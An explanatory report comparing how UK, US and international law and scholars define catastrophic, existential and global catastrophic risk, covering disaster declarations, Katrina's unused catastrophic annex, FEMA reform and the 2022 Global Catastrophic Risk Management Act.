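# How laws and governments define catastrophic and extreme risk

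## What an official definition of catastrophe does

Governments and international bodies use the terms catastrophic risk, extreme risk and existential risk for the worst dangers they plan for. Lawmakers, emergency planners, health officials and financial supervisors have each written definitions of such terms. Such a definition sets the threshold at which a flood, an epidemic or a market crash is too severe for ordinary arrangements, and someone must write a report, release money, draw up a plan or hold more capital.

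Governments set very different thresholds for catastrophe. The UK's National Risk Register lists the serious risks facing the country and scores each for likelihood and impact. The UK Government's *A Guide to the 2026 National Risk Register* (2026) classes a nationwide power cut as a catastrophic risk because it would also take down water, transport and communications. In this edition, officials raised the loss of drinking water to the same top impact score after new analysis pointed to much worse effects on essential services than they had expected. Either event could earn that score without hurting anyone outside Britain. A British power cut would fall far short of the U.S. definition of "global catastrophic risk", a term Congress reserves for events that could significantly harm or set back human civilization at the global scale. That definition has been in the U.S. Code's *Title 6—Domestic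 Security* since December 2022.

Under the Cabinet Office's *Risk assessment methodology*, written for the 2023 register, assessors score mainly domestic effects, even when the event happens abroad. In the 2026 edition, a nuclear miscalculation not involving the UK or its allies therefore has a lower impact score than the blackout. That ranking suits someone deciding how many backup generators British hospitals need, but not someone asking which event would be worse for the world. A severe pandemic meets both the UK and US standards. UK officials give it their top impact score, on the assumption that up to half the population falls ill, and Congress names it among its own examples.

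### What the label sets off

The smallest effect of an official definition is that a risk is listed in a register, which local planners and businesses can use to build their own plans. The 2026 register has 95 entries (87 standalone risks and 8 linked scenarios). Each catastrophic risk also has an internal operational plan, according to the UK Government's (2025) update on its response to the COVID-19 inquiry. The plan divides the work between the Cabinet Office, which coordinates the rest of government, and the department that leads on that risk.

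In the US, the label creates a duty to report. The Secretary of Homeland Security and the head of FEMA, the federal disaster agency, must coordinate an assessment of global catastrophic risk with sixteen named groups of officials, whose members include the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff and the director of the US Geological Survey. The law gave the Secretary a year to send Congress the first report and requires another every ten years.

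Other definitions govern the use of money or power. When a US president declares a major disaster under the Stafford Act, the main federal disaster-relief law, the affected states can receive federal aid. The UK's Civil Contingencies Act 2004 lets ministers make temporary emergency regulations if an event meets the Act's definition of an emergency. Insurers in the European Union must hold enough capital to survive a loss so large that it has only a 0.5% chance of occurring in the next year, and they bear the cost of holding that capital whether or not the loss occurs.

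The label also affects risks that are not eligible for it. UK officials give impact scores from 1 to 5 only to acute risks, meaning discrete events that need an emergency response. They analyse chronic risks, which cause harm continuously over years, separately. These include climate change, antimicrobial resistance and artificial intelligence. The Cabinet Office puts deaths from antimicrobial resistance at almost 1.3 million a year worldwide and 7,600 a year in the UK. Antimicrobial resistance cannot score a 5 however many people it kills, because the scale does not apply to chronic risks. It affects the register's scores only by making acute events more likely or worse.

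### Five ways to draw the line

Official texts draw the threshold with one of five devices, or sometimes with two at once:

1. A threshold in words. Drafters describe the harm and leave an official to judge whether a given danger fits the description.
2. A threshold in numbers. Drafters fix a count of deaths or injuries, or a sum of money.
3. A score on a matrix. Assessors rate each risk for likelihood and for impact and plot it on a grid. In the UK, "catastrophic" is simply the name of the highest impact score.
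4. A return period. Regulators fix how rare the event has to be, such as a loss that comes once in 200 years on average.
5. A declaration. A named official, such as the director-general of the World Health Organization (WHO), decides that an event qualifies.

A definition in words leaves the difficult judgement to whoever applies it. If harvests failed across one continent and food prices doubled everywhere else, two careful officials could disagree about whether this was a setback to civilization at the global scale, because Congress did not say how much harm is "significant". A numerical threshold would settle that disagreement, but someone would then have to forecast the deaths, and the same evidence may support a forecast on either side of the threshold.

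A matrix score combines kinds of harm that have no common unit. UK assessors score harm on seven dimensions, including deaths, economic damage, public outrage and damage to international relations, and then merge the results into a single figure. A reader who sees only a final score of 5 cannot tell which kind of harm produced it.

With a return period, the regulator fixes the likelihood and asks how large the harm would be. With the first three devices, the drafter instead describes or grades the harm, and an analyst can then ask how likely it is. Return periods work for storms and share prices because analysts have long records of losses to fit a model to. They are close to useless for human extinction, which has no such record.

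A legislature or regulator can set the other four thresholds years before anything happens, whereas an official declares an emergency when one has begun or is close. The official usually applies a definition in words, so the result depends on both the wording and that person's willingness to act on it.

### How binding each kind of text is

The US statute that defines global catastrophic risk requires federal officials to assess that risk and report on it.

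The International Health Regulations, the WHO's rules on the cross-border spread of disease, are binding international law, but a member state can reject new regulations or amendments, or enter reservations, within a fixed period. The WHO also has no real means of punishing a state that accepts the rules and then ignores them.

Resolutions of the UN General Assembly are only recommendations to member states, except on internal matters such as the UN's budget. The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy democracies, can adopt decisions that bind its members, but it defined "critical risk" in a recommendation. Members are politically expected to follow recommendations but are not legally obliged to.

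Government guidance comes last. The UK Government's *National Risk Register 2026* (2026) is labelled "Guidance", and no one is legally required to read it. It is intended for risk and resilience practitioners, including those in businesses and voluntary groups.

A definition's legal force is a poor guide to its practical effect, though. The register is the public version of the National Security Risk Assessment, the UK government's internal ranking of serious risks, and officials write operational plans for the risks they class as catastrophic. The American definition is set in statute, but the statute requires a report only once a decade.

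### Hazards, threats and the arithmetic of likelihood

A hazard is a natural or accidental source of harm, such as an earthquake or a chemical leak. A threat usually involves someone's intent. Official usage is looser, and the U.S. Code lists asteroids and supervolcanoes under "threats". The difference still matters when officials estimate probabilities. UK assessors can use data and models of past events for floods and accidents, but for attacks they weigh the adversary's intent and capability and the target's vulnerability.

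Impact is the amount of harm an event would do if it happened. Likelihood is the chance that it happens at least once within a stated period, called the time horizon. The UK uses five years for non-malicious risks and two for malicious ones, because it judges that malicious threats change faster. A likelihood means very little without a time horizon, since almost anything becomes probable over a long enough period.

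A return period is the inverse of an event's annual probability. A 1-in-200-year flood has a 0.5% chance of being equalled or exceeded in any one year, so a town that had one last year could have another at any time, including this year.

To compare a return period with a likelihood over several years, start from the chance of escape. If the annual probability is p, the chance of getting through one year unharmed is 1 − p, and the chance of getting through T years in a row is (1 − p) multiplied by itself T times. Whatever remains is the probability P of at least one event:

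P = 1 − (1 − p)^T

A 200-year flood has an annual probability, p, of 0.005. The probability of at least one such flood over five years, P, is about 2.5%, which is in the UK's 1–5% likelihood band. Over two years, the horizon for attacks, P is just under 1%, which is one band lower. Over 200 years, P is about 63% rather than 100%, because some 200-year periods have several such floods and others have none.

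The formula assumes that p is the same every year and that each year's outcome is independent of the last. These assumptions are reasonable for asteroid strikes. They are less reasonable for floods in a warming climate, and even less so for wars, since one tense year tends to follow another.

### How scholars define the same terms

"Existential risk" and "global catastrophic risk" were academic terms before Congress took them up. The philosopher Nick Bostrom coined "existential risk". *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority* (Bostrom 2013) defines it as a risk that could wipe out intelligent life from Earth too early, or could permanently destroy most of its potential to develop in desirable ways. In his 2020 book *The Precipice*, the philosopher Toby Ord shortened this to a risk that threatens the destruction of humanity's long-term potential. Greaves (2023), in *Concepts of existential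 catastrophe*, regards the two definitions as essentially equivalent, since extinction would also destroy that potential. Global catastrophic risk is the wider class, and the usual reference for it is a 2008 book that Bostrom edited with Milan Ćirković. The book's website, the Future of Humanity Institute's *Global Catastrophic Risks*, counts a disaster that kills 10 million people or costs 10 trillion dollars as a global catastrophe, but not one that kills 10,000 people or costs 10 billion dollars.

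The editors gave one case that clearly qualifies and one that clearly does not, a thousandfold apart, and wrote that they saw no need yet for a precise cut-off in between. People still often cite the larger pair of figures as a threshold. Baum (2009), reviewing the book for the journal *Risk Analysis*, already gave the definition as roughly 10 million deaths or 10 trillion dollars in damage, or more. Sundaram and Mani (2025), in *Existential Risk and Global Catastrophic Risk*, a review for the UN's disaster risk office and the International Science Council, found this the most widely used definition in the field and called its figures relatively arbitrary.

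Later authors have preferred to set the threshold as a share of the world's population. A 2016 report for the Global Challenges Foundation used a loss of at least 10%, which today would mean around 800 million deaths, some eighty times the older figure of 10 million. Kemp and colleagues (2022) used 25% in *Climate Endgame* to distinguish losses without historical precedent, and conceded that both percentages are partly arbitrary. The choice of threshold affects whether COVID-19 counts as a global catastrophe. Sundaram and Mani put deaths from COVID-19 at 7 million, with upper estimates as high as 20 million. The pandemic therefore meets the 10 million threshold on some estimates but not others, and falls far below the 10% threshold on all of them.

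The dispute over "existential" is more about which kinds of outcome count than about how much harm they do. In *Fireside Chat with Toby Ord* (2018), Ord complained that the word makes people think only of extinction, when the idea also covers other outcomes so serious that humanity cannot let even one happen and so cannot learn by trial and error. Greaves's examples are a nuclear war whose few survivors live at subsistence level and never rebuild, and a totalitarian regime that takes permanent control of the world. Congress defined existential risk more narrowly, as the potential for human extinction alone. This definition has a practical advantage, because an agency can tell what extinction is without first deciding what a desirable future would look like. Kemp and colleagues think the usual scholarly wording leaves that question open. But a permanent world dictatorship is therefore not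 an existential risk in American law, although it could still qualify as a global catastrophic risk.

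## The "catastrophic incident" in US emergency law

Congress defined "catastrophic incident" in 2006, a year after Hurricane Katrina flooded New Orleans. But a president cannot declare one, because presidents declare disasters under an older law, the Stafford Act, which has no separate category for catastrophes.

### How a disaster declaration works

The Stafford Act lets the president declare either an emergency or a major disaster. (FEMA can itself issue a third kind of declaration to help states fight wildfires that might become major disasters.) The act defines an emergency as any occasion on which the president decides that states need federal help to save lives, to protect property and public health, or to avert "the threat of a catastrophe". An emergency can have any cause, and the president can declare one even while a hurricane is still at sea.

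A major disaster has a narrower definition. It must be a natural catastrophe, or a fire, flood or explosion from any cause, and the president must decide that the damage is severe enough to warrant this larger form of aid.

Normally, the governor first puts the state's emergency plan into action and uses the state's own people and supplies. If the governor finds that the event is beyond what the state and its local governments can handle, the governor asks the president for a declaration. FEMA compares the estimated damage with its own indicators and advises the president, who can approve or refuse the request. Even after a declaration, the state traditionally has to ask for each thing it wants, such as drinking water or search teams, and FEMA finds an agency to supply it. Emergency managers call this a "pull" system.

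A president can act without a governor's request only by declaring an emergency, and only where the main responsibility is federal, according to an analysis of the Act by the Congressional Research Service, which advises Congress. An emergency declaration also provides less aid than a major disaster declaration. Spending is limited to $5 million unless the president approves more, and none of it can go towards rebuilding a damaged school or bridge. Under a major disaster declaration, federal money can pay for rebuilding, unemployment benefits and crisis counselling.

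FEMA's main indicator for rebuilding aid is the estimated cost of that aid per state resident. The threshold for fiscal year 2026 was $1.97, according to the National League of Cities' *FEMA Review Council Final Report Signals Major Shift in Federal Disaster Policy* (2026). A state of five million people would reach it with $9.85 million of eligible costs. The indicator guides FEMA's advice but does not bind the president, because section 320 of the Act bars officials from denying an area aid solely because of a formula based on income or population.

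There is no higher threshold. Katrina did about $126 billion of damage in 2013 dollars, but it was legally a major disaster, the same category as a flood that barely passes the indicator. The Act does not use "catastrophe" to mark a higher level either, since its examples of natural catastrophes include snowstorms and mudslides.

After very large disasters, some policymakers propose a fourth type of declaration, "catastrophic". Supporters think it could release more money and automatically start a faster response. Opponents expect governors to request whichever declaration brings the most money, and presidents to find it hard to refuse them after a disaster.

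Analysts at the Congressional Research Service tested which events would qualify. They ranked past American disasters by cost and set the threshold at different fractions of the cost of the most expensive one, Katrina. At 50%, only Katrina qualified. At 40%, Hurricane Sandy did too, and at 30%, so did Hurricane Andrew. The analysts then added three hypothetical disasters, including a huge Californian storm and an earthquake on the San Andreas fault. A threshold set this way rises whenever a costlier event is added, even a hypothetical one. The storm became the costliest event on the list, and Katrina no longer qualified at 50%.

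### Katrina and the unused annex

The Department of Homeland Security (DHS) had a plan for catastrophes when Katrina struck. Its National Response Plan of December 2004 included a Catastrophic Incident Annex, under which federal agencies would "push" help towards a disaster area without waiting for the state to ask. Only the Secretary of Homeland Security, or someone the Secretary chose, could activate it. *Department of Homeland Security*, a chapter of the Senate investigators' 2006 report on Katrina, explains that the annex let officials speed up the usual rules on requests or, in extreme circumstances, suspend them. Most supplies, however, would still wait at centres near the disaster until state or local commanders called for them.

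A separate Supplement to the annex set out the teams and supplies each agency would send, but it was still a draft when Katrina made landfall on 29 August 2005.

Officials were warned before Katrina. In a 2004 exercise called Hurricane Pam, planners estimated that a catastrophic storm at New Orleans could kill 60,000 people. Two days before landfall, the National Weather Service forecast that a category 4 or 5 hurricane would hit the city. That Saturday Janet Benini, a former White House official who had worked on the Supplement, emailed a manager at FEMA to ask if there was any talk of using the catastrophic plan. He said he had heard none. On Tuesday Michael Chertoff, the Secretary of Homeland Security, declared Katrina an "incident of national significance" but never activated the annex, as reported in Government Executive's *DHS failed to use catastrophe response plan in Katrina’s wake*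 (2005).

DHS later argued that the annex was only for events with little or no notice, when federal officials cannot prepare with the state beforehand. This argument had some basis, since FEMA had written the Supplement for no-notice and short-notice incidents, according to GAO's *National Preparedness* (2013), a review by Congress's audit office.

Both congressional inquiries rejected the argument. *A Failure of Initiative*, the House committee's 2006 report, accepted that the annex might be especially suited to sudden events. But the annex said only that a catastrophe *may* come with little or no warning, which does not exclude one that officials can see coming. In the chapter *Federal Preparations*, the senators called the DHS reading "illogical" and pointed out that the draft Supplement covered an incident that "has resulted or will result" in mass casualties or a mass evacuation. A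 forecast is enough to satisfy "will result". The White House similarly held that in future catastrophes, federal agencies should push help to people whether or not there had been a warning.

The committees were right about this. A warning gives officials more time to send help, and there seems to be no good reason to send less when they have one.

Without a clear instruction from Chertoff, some officials in the field improvised. Craig Fugate, who then ran emergency management in Florida, shipped water and ice to Mississippi without a formal request, and a FEMA coordinator promised to sort out the paperwork later. In Louisiana, FEMA hired more than 100 ambulances that the state had not asked for. Other FEMA staff followed the normal rules and waited for written requests when state and local officials asked for supplies on conference calls. Some of those supplies never came.

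It is hard to know how much activating the annex would have helped. The senators thought it could have moved some people and equipment sooner, but they called their examples speculative because agencies had never trained to use it. But Colonel Jeff Smith, a senior Louisiana emergency official, told the House committee that the failure to use the annex was the biggest single federal failure, and that with it federal troops would have arrived days earlier. Yet when the head of FEMA asked him the day before landfall whether Louisiana had any unmet needs, Smith said no. A pull system can fail in a catastrophe because the people who must ask for help may not yet know what they will need.

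### What Congress wrote in 2006

The Post-Katrina Emergency Management Reform Act put a definition of "catastrophic incident" into the U.S. Code. It covers a natural disaster, a terrorist attack or any other disaster that people cause, so long as the event results in "extraordinary levels of casualties or damage or disruption severely affecting" one or more things on a list. The list consists of the population (including mass evacuations), infrastructure, the environment, the economy, national morale and government functions, "in an area". (Congress wrote a longer version of the term into a separate law in 2022.)

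Congress did not put a number on "extraordinary levels" or say what to compare them with. Fifty deaths would be extraordinary for a thunderstorm but not for a major earthquake. The three kinds of harm are alternatives, so an event that killed nobody could qualify through damage or disruption alone. It is also unclear whether "severely affecting" applies to all three or only to disruption. If it applies only to disruption, extraordinary damage would be enough, whatever its wider effects.

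The list is also broad. It includes national morale, so a terrorist attack with a fairly small death toll might count if it frightened the whole country. There is no agreed way to measure morale, and the definition does not name an official to judge it. For a major disaster, by contrast, Congress expressly left the judgement to the president.

The phrase "in an area" sets a low geographical threshold, so the destruction of one city would be enough. The 2004 plan also said that a catastrophe could have prolonged national effects and even threaten national security, but Congress left that description out of the 2006 definition. The Congressional Research Service still says that a catastrophic incident generally has consequences beyond a single state, though the statute does not require this.

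The definition does not mention warning time, so it does not support the old DHS argument. But it uses the present tense, "results in", and on the Saturday before landfall Katrina had not yet had any such effect on New Orleans, so a cautious official could still hesitate to call it a catastrophic incident.

That matters less because Congress gave the president a separate power in 2006 to send federal help without a specific request in order to save lives, prevent suffering or limit severe damage. The power applies in any declared emergency or major disaster, even if no one has called the event catastrophic.

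The term has more effect on planning. Congress defined "surge capacity" as the ability to quickly and substantially increase rescue teams, food, shelter, medical care, staff and other resources during a catastrophic incident. It also told FEMA to plan a Surge Capacity Force, with staff from other federal agencies who could be ready to deploy, though the force can respond to other disasters too.

FEMA also had to revise the annex, finish the Supplement, and report to Congress every year on the resources needed to respond to a catastrophic incident. GAO found that FEMA sent no report for fiscal years 2007 to 2011. FEMA sent the first one in August 2012, without the resource estimates that Congress had asked for.

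FEMA had finished the Supplement in September 2006, just before the Act passed. It listed 152 tasks, each with a responsible agency and a starting time. In a nuclear incident, for example, DHS had to activate a Coast Guard force within 30 minutes of the Secretary calling the event catastrophic, and that force would send three hazardous-materials teams. By 2013, FEMA officials planned to replace both the annex and the Supplement with plans for disasters of every size. The draft of the new federal plan had 1,216 tasks but generally gave no exact time for starting them, and calling an event catastrophic would no longer trigger deadlines.

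### Planning for the worst case

Craig Fugate, then head of FEMA, told a Senate committee in *Catastrophic Preparedness* (2011) that government could not handle a catastrophe alone, and that FEMA's plans would now also rely on businesses, charities and neighbours. He called this approach "Whole Community".

FEMA gave its planners a single worst case, a disaster that struck without notice and affected about 7 million people across 25,000 square miles. By GAO's figures, Katrina had affected just over half a million people across about 90,000 square miles. FEMA's scenario therefore involved roughly fourteen times as many people in less than a third of the area, which is more like a disaster across a group of cities than one along a coastline.

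FEMA also worked out its needs one resource at a time. Tim Manning, a former FEMA deputy administrator, described the method in the Australian Institute for Disaster Resilience's *Maximum of Maximums*. Planners estimated how many people would need long-term shelter after each of the disasters they had modelled. The highest estimate was for a hurricane at Miami, at up to five million people, while his other examples ranged from 600,000 to 1.6 million. The Miami figure became the national target for shelter.

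This approach lets planners compare the number of beds the country needs with the number it has, without deciding which disasters count as "extraordinary". Its weakness is that the target depends on which disasters planners consider. Fugate's examples of regional catastrophic planning included earthquakes, hurricanes, dam failures and a nuclear detonation, but not a pandemic, in which people need hospital beds far more than shelter.

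### Whether a pandemic is a "major disaster"

Until 1988, the Stafford Act defined a major disaster with a list of events ending in "or other catastrophe", which a lawyer could easily have read to include a pandemic. That year Congress replaced the phrase with "any natural catastrophe", followed by examples that range from hurricanes to drought but do not include disease. It kept only fire, flood and explosion as events that count whatever their cause.

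The case for counting a pandemic as a natural catastrophe rests on the word "including", which normally introduces examples rather than a complete list. A new virus that spreads from animals to people is natural, and it is a catastrophe if it kills enough people. The case against is that every example Congress chose is an event of weather, water or geology, and courts often read a general phrase in light of the examples beside it. The president must also find "damage" of sufficient severity, and that word is an awkward fit for an illness that doesn't harm buildings.

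On 13 March 2020, President Trump declared a nationwide emergency over COVID-19 without waiting for governors to ask, on the ground that the federal government had the main responsibility. A week later he approved a major disaster declaration for New York at its governor's request, and by mid-April he had done the same for every other state. It was the first time all fifty states had been under major disaster declarations at once.

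A future governor who asks for a major disaster declaration in a pandemic can cite fifty precedents, but they come from one president's decisions, and the 1988 wording is still in the Code. The precedents would also help little if someone had engineered and released the pathogen. On any ordinary reading, that would not be a natural catastrophe, or a fire, flood or explosion. A president could still declare an emergency, which provides narrower aid. The 2006 definition of a catastrophic incident would easily cover the attack, because it includes terrorism and other man-made disasters, but meeting that definition does not release any money.

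Pandemics also make it hard to set a threshold for catastrophe by cost. When the Congressional Research Service compared past disasters, it valued each life lost at $6.3 million and left out the influenza pandemic of 1918–19 because its 675,000 American deaths would have skewed the results. At that value, the deaths alone come to about $4.3 trillion, more than six times the total for the worst disaster it included. If it had included the pandemic and set the threshold at half the cost of the costliest event, no other disaster on its list would have counted as a catastrophe.

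### Proposals to raise the threshold

The current reform proposals mostly concern the lower threshold, the point at which federal aid begins. President Trump set up the FEMA Review Council in January 2025, and on 7 May 2026 it approved a final report that proposes raising the cost indicator to account for inflation. GAO and FEMA had already concluded that the indicator was too low, according to the Congressional Research Service (2026), but FEMA had suspended earlier attempts to change its test after heavy criticism.

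The council calculated that the higher indicator would have reduced declarations by 29% between 2012 and 2025, according to Texas Appleseed's *FEMA Review Council Report*. The council also wants states to spend a minimum amount each year before they can request a declaration. Supporters say a higher indicator would direct federal money towards truly catastrophic events, while the National League of Cities warns that small and rural communities could lose help after severe storms and floods.

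"Truly catastrophic" is an overstatement. Even if FEMA doubled the 2026 indicator, a state of five million people would meet it with less than $20 million in eligible costs. The change would remove many small disasters from the federal system, but it would not distinguish a disaster on the scale of Hurricane Katrina from an ordinary bad flood.

The administration can change FEMA's criteria for recommending a declaration without new legislation. But at least half of the council's recommendations need Congress to act, according to Bloomberg Government's *Trump’s FEMA Council Backs Overhaul of Disaster Response* (2026). Many of them resemble parts of a bipartisan House bill. In Michigan Public's *A Trump council recommends overhauling FEMA. Here are 3 key changes* (2026), a former FEMA chief of staff described that bill as a possible way to enact the changes. A House committee approved one broad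 reform bill, the FEMA Act of 2025, in September 2025. As of mid-May 2026, that act had no Senate companion, and the council's report was with the administration for review.

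## The US statute that defines global catastrophic risk

The Global Catastrophic Risk Management Act of 2022 deals with disasters far larger than Hurricane Katrina. Congress passed it as part of that year's defence authorization act, the annual law on military policy. It requires the Secretary of Homeland Security and the head of FEMA to assess the risk of a global catastrophe, and to plan how Americans would get food, water and shelter after a catastrophe in the United States. The act uses different definitions for the two tasks, and legislators rewrote several of them in the six months between the first bill and the final law.

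### From Senate bill to defence act

Rob Portman, an Ohio Republican, and Gary Peters, a Michigan Democrat, introduced the *Global Catastrophic Risk Management Act of 2022* (S. 4488) in the U.S. Senate in June 2022. The bill would have given the president 90 days to set up an interagency committee on global catastrophic risk, co-chaired by a senior representative of the president and a deputy administrator of FEMA. With the committee's help, the president would have assessed the risk, checked whether the federal government could keep running after a global catastrophe, and written a strategy for meeting civilians' basic needs.

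In July, Mark Green of Tennessee proposed adding nearly the same text to the House's defence bill, in the U.S. House of Representatives' *Amendment to Rules Committee Print 117–54* (2022). Later that month, Michael McCaul of Texas introduced a separate House bill with the same title. Its last major step was referral to a subcommittee the next day, according to ProPublica's *Global Catastrophic Risk Management Act of 2022* (2022).

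The Senate's homeland security committee, which Peters chaired, considered S. 4488 on 3 August. Portman and Alex Padilla, a California Democrat, offered a substitute text that incorporated technical advice from federal agencies, and the committee approved it by voice vote. The substitute required a report every ten years instead of a single report, but removed the one-year deadline for the basic-needs strategy.

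In October, Peters and Portman proposed adding a new version to the Senate's text of the defence bill. Their amendment, printed in the Congressional Record (2022) for 11 October, gave the interagency committee's work to the Secretary of Homeland Security and dropped the committee. Negotiators from both chambers then settled the final defence act, and the Congressional Record (2022) for 8 December contains an explanatory statement for it. The Act became law on 23 December with further changes.

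| | June bill | August substitute | October amendment | Final Act |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Global catastrophic risk | Events that could "significantly harm, set back, or destroy" civilization | Same | Same | Events that could "significantly harm or set back" civilization |
| Global catastrophic and existential threats | Could harm or destroy civilization at the global scale, or cause extinction | Same | Same | Could cause systemic failure or destruction of critical infrastructure, or significant harm to civilization |
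| Who is in charge | President, with a committee | President, with a committee | Secretary of Homeland Security | Secretary and head of FEMA |
| Report to Congress | Once | Every ten years | Every ten years | Every ten years |
| Forecast of rising or falling risk | 30 years | 30 years | 30 years | 10 years |
| Review of plans to keep government running | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Deadline for basic-needs strategy | One year | None | None | None |

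The Senate committee report on the Act is a risky guide to what Congress meant, although lawyers often use such reports for that purpose, because it explains the August text. The Committee on Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs published the report, *Global Catastrophic Risk Management Act of 2022* (2022), on 13 December, ten days before the Act became law. It describes an interagency committee that the Act does not create, and its summary of the risks still includes the words "or destroy".

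### What happened to the committee

S. 4488 set no end date for the interagency committee, so its members could have kept meeting between reports. In *A Step Forward in Mitigating Existential Threats*, the science-policy group FAS described the bill as a way to create an interagency taskforce and called it the first critical step towards a national preparedness plan.

Under the final Act, the Secretary and the head of FEMA must coordinate with senior officials from other agencies while preparing the assessment, but the Act doesn't require anyone to meet after it is finished. The Act also gives the Secretary no new authority, except to coordinate and help develop the assessments and reports. If the Department of Energy were slow to supply an estimate of nuclear risk, the Secretary could not use this law to compel it to do so. A committee chaired by the president's representative would probably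 have had more influence.

The loss may be small. The bill gave the committee no budget, and its main job after the first few years would have been writing a report once a decade. It might have stopped meeting, as interagency committees with little to do tend to.

Two other omissions probably matter more. The June bill put the Director of National Intelligence on the committee and required a review of how well intelligence and early-warning systems could detect these threats. The October amendment left out the director, and the final Act left out the review.

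Congress also dropped the review of continuity plans, which are meant to keep essential government functions going in an emergency. Carson and Rogers, two former members of Congress who wrote in support of the bill in Breaking Defense, had called both this review and the risk assessment critical steps. The review was the only task that S. 4488 expressly required officials to base on the assessment's findings, so without it the Act does not require anyone to use the assessment to change a plan.

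### Civilization and extinction

The removal of "or destroy" from the definition of global catastrophic risk probably changed nothing, because anything that destroyed civilization would also significantly harm it. A lawyer could argue that Congress cut the words to exclude destruction, but then the law would cover a setback to civilization and not its end. This reading would also leave a gap, because the Act's definition of existential risk covers only extinction. A war that ended civilization everywhere but left a few million scattered survivors would fit neither term. It is much more likely that someone thought "or destroy" was redundant.

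The June bill defined existential risk as "the risk of human extinction". The definition changed in August, and the U.S. Code now has "the potential for an outcome that would result in human extinction". The newer wording fits a catastrophe that leaves too few survivors to sustain a population, even if extinction takes another century.

The Act sets no minimum probability for global catastrophic or existential risk. Under its definitions, every existential risk is also a global catastrophic risk, because human extinction would harm civilization at the global scale. Most global catastrophic risks are not existential.

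### Threats that need not be global

Negotiators made a much bigger change to the definition of "global catastrophic and existential threats". Until October, a threat had to be capable of harming or destroying civilization at the global scale, or of causing extinction. Under the final Act, a threat qualifies if it could cause "systemic failure or destruction of critical infrastructure" or significant harm to human civilization. The Act also drops the words "at the global scale" from the test of harm to civilization.

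The Act takes its definition of critical infrastructure from a 2001 law, which covers systems and assets so vital to the United States that losing them would debilitate the country's security, economy or public health. A cyberattack that shut down the American power grid for months would therefore count as a "global catastrophic and existential threat", even if no other country lost power and nobody thought humanity might die out.

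The definition could be even broader, because "systemic" may apply only to "failure" and not to "destruction". The destruction of one vital dam might then qualify. It would be odd to call that an existential threat, and a sensible official would read the phrase in light of the pandemics and nuclear wars that Congress gave as examples.

There is a reasonable case for a low threshold. Modern societies depend on electricity, water and communications, so a threat that can bring down several of these systems in a large country might well harm other countries too. An official who looks for such threats early may catch some that would otherwise seem to endanger only one country. But Congress kept the old label, "existential threat", so a reader who sees a blackout on an official list of these threats will reasonably assume that someone thinks it could end the human race.

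### Catastrophes at home

The Act also defines "catastrophic incident". The June bill tied the term to the failure of "multiple levels" of US critical infrastructure. The August substitute replaced this with wording close to the 2006 definition in emergency law, including the phrase "in an area".

The 2022 version differs from the older one in two ways. It lists mass evacuations as a separate result alongside casualties, damage and disruption, so an evacuation might qualify by itself. It also adds that a catastrophic incident "may include" one that has prolonged national effects, quickly exceeds local resources, or threatens national security by interrupting government. This addition returns to the language of the plan in force before Katrina, but it has little legal effect because "may include" does not require any of these features.

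Under the Act, a "basic need" is something "the civilian population of the United States" depends on for health, safety and general welfare. The definition lists food, water, shelter, basic communications, basic sanitation and health services, and public safety. Legislators added sanitation and health services in August. Electricity is not on the list, but it could easily qualify as something people need for safety.

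The limit to American civilians matters most in a global disaster. Suppose two countries in Asia fought a nuclear war, and soot from burning cities blocked enough sunlight to ruin harvests worldwide. This would be a global catastrophic risk under any reading of the Act, but the basic-needs strategy would cover only the effects on civilians in the United States. The Act mentions other countries as partners in providing relief. Under it, officials are to describe agreements with allies that would improve US readiness, but they do not have to estimate how many people elsewhere would go hungry.

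The two halves of the Act therefore fit together badly:

| Event | Global catastrophic risk? | Existential risk? | "Threat" under the Act? | Covered by the basic-needs strategy? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US power grid fails for months | Probably not | No | Yes | Yes |
| Earthquake destroys one large US city | No | No | Possibly, through infrastructure | Yes |
| Distant nuclear war causes worldwide famine | Yes | Only if extinction could follow | Yes | Only for effects in the US |
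| Asteroid impact that could kill everyone | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes, for any American survivors |

### Six examples and how they became an agenda

Congress gave six examples of global catastrophic and existential threats: nuclear war, severe global pandemics, supervolcanoes, asteroid or comet impacts, sudden and severe climate change, and deliberate or accidental threats from emerging technologies. The examples did not change between the June bill and the final Act.

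The list is not legally exhaustive. The Act uses the word "include" to introduce these six examples, and it separately requires a comprehensive list of potential threats, including very unlikely ones. Officials could legally add a large solar storm or a collapse of ecosystems.

Congress nevertheless gave the six examples extra weight. Every version of the bill up to October would have required the officials writing the report to consult experts on global catastrophic and existential risks in general, including people from universities and private companies. The final Act requires the Secretary to consult experts regularly, but only on the six subjects listed in the definition. An official with a year to write a report will probably start with those subjects and may well cover no others.

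Readers have already treated the list of examples as instructions. In *Global Existential Risks*, the policy scholar Pielke wrote that Congress had asked for an assessment focused on six areas, including artificial intelligence. The Act does not mention AI. Its sixth example is emerging technologies in general, which could also cover new methods of engineering viruses. The Senate committee did name AI in its report, as a technology whose abuse might pose catastrophic risk.

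The same report shows that the committee had a wider set of dangers in mind. It cites the Global Challenges Foundation on ecological collapse and on weapons of mass destruction, which include nuclear, biological and chemical weapons. The Act names nuclear war but not biological weapons, chemical weapons or ecological collapse.

Only some of the statute's examples have qualifiers. A pandemic must be severe and global, and changes to the climate must be sudden and severe, so gradual warming is not among the examples, even if it eventually does great harm. The statute sets no minimum size for asteroid impacts. Small asteroids hit the Earth fairly often and do no damage, so officials have to set a threshold themselves.

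### What the report must contain

The first report was due by 23 December 2023, so the next is due in December 2033. According to the U.S. Code, the report goes to the armed services committees of both chambers, the Senate's homeland security committee and the House's transportation committee. S. 4488 would have required an unclassified report, but the final Act does not. The research organisation RAND (2024) published the first assessment anyway.

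Each report must estimate the "cumulative" risk over the next thirty years, with separate figures for likelihood and consequences. "Cumulative" seems to mean the total risk from all threats, because the Act later contrasts assessing risk "cumulatively" with assessing it "for particular threats".

If the threats were independent, an analyst could calculate their cumulative likelihood from the chance of avoiding all of them. For six threats, each with a 1% chance of causing a global catastrophe within thirty years, the chance of avoiding all six would be 0.99 to the sixth power, or about 94.1%, so the cumulative likelihood would be about 5.9%. But the threats are not independent. A nuclear war, for example, would make a severe pandemic more likely by destroying hospitals and laboratories.

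This calculation also needs an estimate for each threat, which may not be available. Congress requires estimates for individual threats only "where reasonably feasible and credible", but it makes no such exception for the cumulative estimate. It is hard to see how the total could be credible without credible estimates for the individual threats. The best way to address this problem in the report is under another clause, which calls for an explanation of whatever limits the ability to assess the risk.

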